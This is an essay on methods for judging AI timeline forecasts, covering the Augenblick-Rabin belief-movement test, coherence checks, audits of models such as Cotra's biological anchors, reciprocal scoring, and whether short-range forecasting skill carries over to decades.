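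Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for an earlier AI timeline, makes checkable forecasts without writing a whole scenario. Her predictions for the end of 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, include a 24-hour METR time horizon, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks), and a figure for AI companies' revenue. Each number can be checked against an outside source. She also gave small probabilities to extreme outcomes, and she released all of these predictions after publicly scoring those she made the previous year.

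A reader could track such a forecast during the year. In August the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which implies about 167 by the end of December. To reach Cotra's forecast of 169, the index had to grow slightly faster than that.

### Looking at how the forecast changes

Forecasters should make any revision they can foresee at once, so rational probabilities for a fixed event don't drift in a predictable direction. They still move when evidence arrives, and in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) worked out how much movement to expect.

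Let p be the first probability a forecaster gives, and add up the squares of all the later changes. With no predictable drift, the expected square of each change equals the expected rise in the square of the probability. Adding up the steps cancels everything except the last square minus the first. When the question settles, the probability is 1 or 0, and its square is the same number, which is p on average. The expected total is therefore:

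p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 30% and updates correctly on news, the squares of the changes in their probability should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the answer is known. A forecaster who stays at 30% until then makes one jump, whose square is 0.7² = 0.49 with a 30% chance or 0.3² = 0.09 with a 70% chance, for an average of 0.21. One who learns gradually makes more, smaller jumps with the same average total. Someone who swings ten times between 30% and 50% has already reached 0.40 without becoming any surer of the answer, and is probably overreacting to news.

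Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others, so the excess seems to be a personal habit. Prices on a large betting exchange passed the test once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations.

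The test is weak for one person on one question. If a forecast starts at 50%, the sum of its squared changes has to exceed about 2.69 before a reader can reject rationality with 95% confidence, which would take about 67 swings of 20 points. A single series that barely moves can't fail the test, because the forecaster may have learned little.

Timelines are also hard to judge because people usually publish a median date instead of a probability, and a median can rightly move later just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance each year until it happens. In January 2026 the median is about six and a half years away, in mid-2032. If the event doesn't happen that year, the median in January 2027 is still six and a half years away, which is now mid-2033. The chance that the event happens by the end of 2030 falls from 41% to 34%. In January 2026 the forecaster's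 expected change in that chance was still zero, because there was a 10% chance that the event would happen in 2026 and take the figure to 100%, and 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34% is 41%.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland's past median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project inferred Kokotajlo's earliest medians from probabilities he gave on Metaculus.

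| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both medians then moved about a year and a half earlier by April.

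The passing of time explains only part of the move to later dates in 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years in one year, when time alone would justify roughly one. The rest came from evidence that progress was slower than he had expected. A move that large isn't necessarily erratic, because someone who gives 5% to each year near the median needs to shift only about 17 points of probability to produce it. The square of 0.17 is about 0.03, and a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect squared changes to total 0.25 by the time the question resolves.

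The earlier moves are more suspicious. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%, and by mid-2024 his median for expert-level AI was 2035. If someone rationally gives an event a 10% chance, the chance that they will ever raise it to 50% is at most one in five, because otherwise the average of their future beliefs would exceed 10%. One such rise proves little, but Kokotajlo and Cotra also began with late dates and moved them much earlier, which suggests that people who studied the question around 2020 started with probabilities that were too low. All three were responding to much the same evidence, so their moves are weaker evidence of this than three independent cases would be.

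Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made the same complaint about the updates that followed METR's report on Anthropic, writing that many looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had already been describing their faster progress. Anyone who expected METR to confirm this should have updated before the report came out. In August even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the team inferred in November. A large revision was the right response to evidence that surprising, but if Mowshowitz is right, the August probability was too low.

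Revisions are also hard to interpret when the question being forecast changes. Since August, the project's dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. It had not made clear whether its earlier dates did too. If governments slowed development, the August forecasts could no longer be judged by whether events happened on the predicted dates.

### Checking whether related forecasts fit together

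A person's forecasts can contradict one another, and a reader can find the contradiction without knowing anything about AI. The chance that something happens by 2035 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030. If office work includes writing software, an AI that can do all office work can't be more likely to arrive by 2028 than an AI that can write software.

Conditional forecasts give a stronger test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 20% chance that AI will write nearly all software by 2028, and a 5% chance of human-level AI by 2030 if that doesn't happen. The last two forecasts imply that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is at most 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5% = 24%, so at least one of the three is wrong. Tetlock's experts failed a simpler version of this test when their probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to more than 1.

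AI 2027's graph of how long a software task AI could complete did not match the typical output of the team's model for a 2027 date. When Lifland and Kokotajlo compared both with METR's measurements, progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph and 104% of the pace in the model. So readers could have judged progress to be far behind the forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on which they used. The team acknowledged the error.

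Predicting an early date also implies that some developments should be visible before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applied this reasoning by asking what AI should be able to do inside Anthropic on the way to AGI. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also found that some of Anthropic's statements sounded like a probability above 50% while others did not. Readers can't check a date against anything else until the forecaster settles on one probability.

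Forecasts can be coherent and still consistently wrong. For example, someone who gives every AI milestone a 1% chance this century passes all of these coherence tests.

### Auditing the model behind the date

Some timelines come from an explicit calculation, and a reader can check its steps even when the predicted date is decades away. The most influential example was Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her projection centred on the 2050s.

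According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors report mostly held up better than its critics' did. Cotra correctly predicted that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models, and she foresaw the boom. But the report's forecast date was about twenty years too late, according to the review, and Cotra had already moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022.

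A model with a sound structure can still produce a bad date, because the date depends on rates of growth. Suppose a model assumes that training needs a trillion times as much effective computation as in 2020, which is twelve factors of ten. If effective computation grows about 3.2-fold a year, it gains a factor of ten every two years and reaches that level in 2044. If it grows tenfold a year, it reaches that level in 2032. Both versions use the same assumptions about brains, chips and learning.

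Errors in the starting point also move the date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's objection about a quantity that Cotra had estimated at about two and a half factors of ten, or roughly 300. At the slower rate in the example, an error of that size would move the date by five years. Another commenter on the blog thought that trying to date AGI was the wrong use of effort. On this view, someone before the industrial revolution would have done better to work out which industries it would change first than to guess its year. Cotra's report deserves credit by that standard, since its ideas have lasted longer than its predicted date.

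The AI Futures Project's August forecast is simple enough for a reader to recalculate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start with how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI's help. They assume that the gain (that number minus 1) doubles at a steady rate, then calculate when the speed-up becomes so large that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

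Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
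| Speed-up today is 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |

The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers, which nobody has measured well. The highest estimate comes from employees of a company that benefits from optimism about AI. METR thinks its own estimates of the speedup are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it.

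The team was somewhat reassured that it got similar dates from forecasts based on METR's time horizons, on this speed-up and on AI companies' revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple version's output before setting the inputs for his speed-up estimate.

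An audit can catch plain errors. Corrections to the AI 2027 model were one reason Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. But an audit can't reveal what the model leaves out, and people can adjust for those omissions in the wrong direction. In August 2026 Lifland was glad to have once forecast a superhuman AI programmer for 2030, though his model gave December 2028. By November he expected an AI good enough to replace all of a company's researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027.

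### Scoring forecasters on predicting one another

When an outcome may not be known in time to be useful, Tetlock and others have tried scoring forecasts against other people's judgment instead. In reciprocal scoring, two groups of careful forecasters work separately, and each earns more the closer its answer is to the other's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if each group expects the other to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the obvious one for both to choose.

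Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did settle, so they could check the forecasts against outcomes. They randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The method can also help with forecasts about what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using similar methods to judge explanations and to find which short-term questions would be most informative about a long-term risk.

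Scoring forecasters by how closely they match other careful forecasters catches careless and eccentric answers, but it penalises anyone who is right when the others are wrong. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Scored by squared distance from the superforecasters' answer, a participant who believed 50% would have received a penalty of 0.23 for saying so and none for saying 2.3%. Once AI won the medal, the Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.25 for 50% and 0.95 for 2.3%.

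Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so someone who expects that group to be wrong has a reason to copy the mistake. Any number can be a stable answer if everyone expects everyone else to give it. The method may have worked in the experiment because both groups had plenty of shared information that pointed the right way. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress together, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it. Using two groups with different training would make a shared error less likely, and also asking people for their own beliefs would record any disagreement.

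### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

A reader may also want to know whether to trust the person who made the forecast. Some people are good at short-range forecasting, but few people have made long-range forecasts precise enough to show whether the skill extends to decades. Open Philanthropy notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check when an agency stops publishing the relevant figures.

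Tetlock has one of the few suitable datasets, because he asked people in 1988 and 1997 for the chances of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). The questions covered things that change slowly, namely which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

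*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that a forecaster gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that didn't. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' advantage grew as the period lengthened. On borders, the score was 0.86 over only 5 years.

These results are good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can be useful, and that a forecast's subject can matter more than how far ahead it looks, but they transfer poorly to AI. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes the high scores partly to easy questions, and ranking countries by their risk of building a bomb is easier when a few of them already have weapons programmes. The scale also ignores calibration, so a forecaster could score 0.97 with probabilities that were all far too high. The comparison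 between groups doesn't show whether the individuals who did best over 5 years also did best over 25.

In the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate on the questions that have settled, but they disagreed about the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views. So far, their overall short-run records are too similar to show which group is right about 2100. The experts did better on the four closely related AI questions, but this favours them only slightly.

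Individual records are no more conclusive. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's next five years. Alexander thought it could pass for a slightly garbled history of what followed, though Kokotajlo accepts that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Five years is a long test for an AI forecast, but people noticed the essay because it had turned out well, and nobody has counted how many similar essays from 2021 turned out badly.

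Lifland's short-range record is among the best anywhere, and he ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060. He had sensibly assumed that self-selection biased people in AI safety towards early dates. By April 2025 his median for expert-level AI was 2031.
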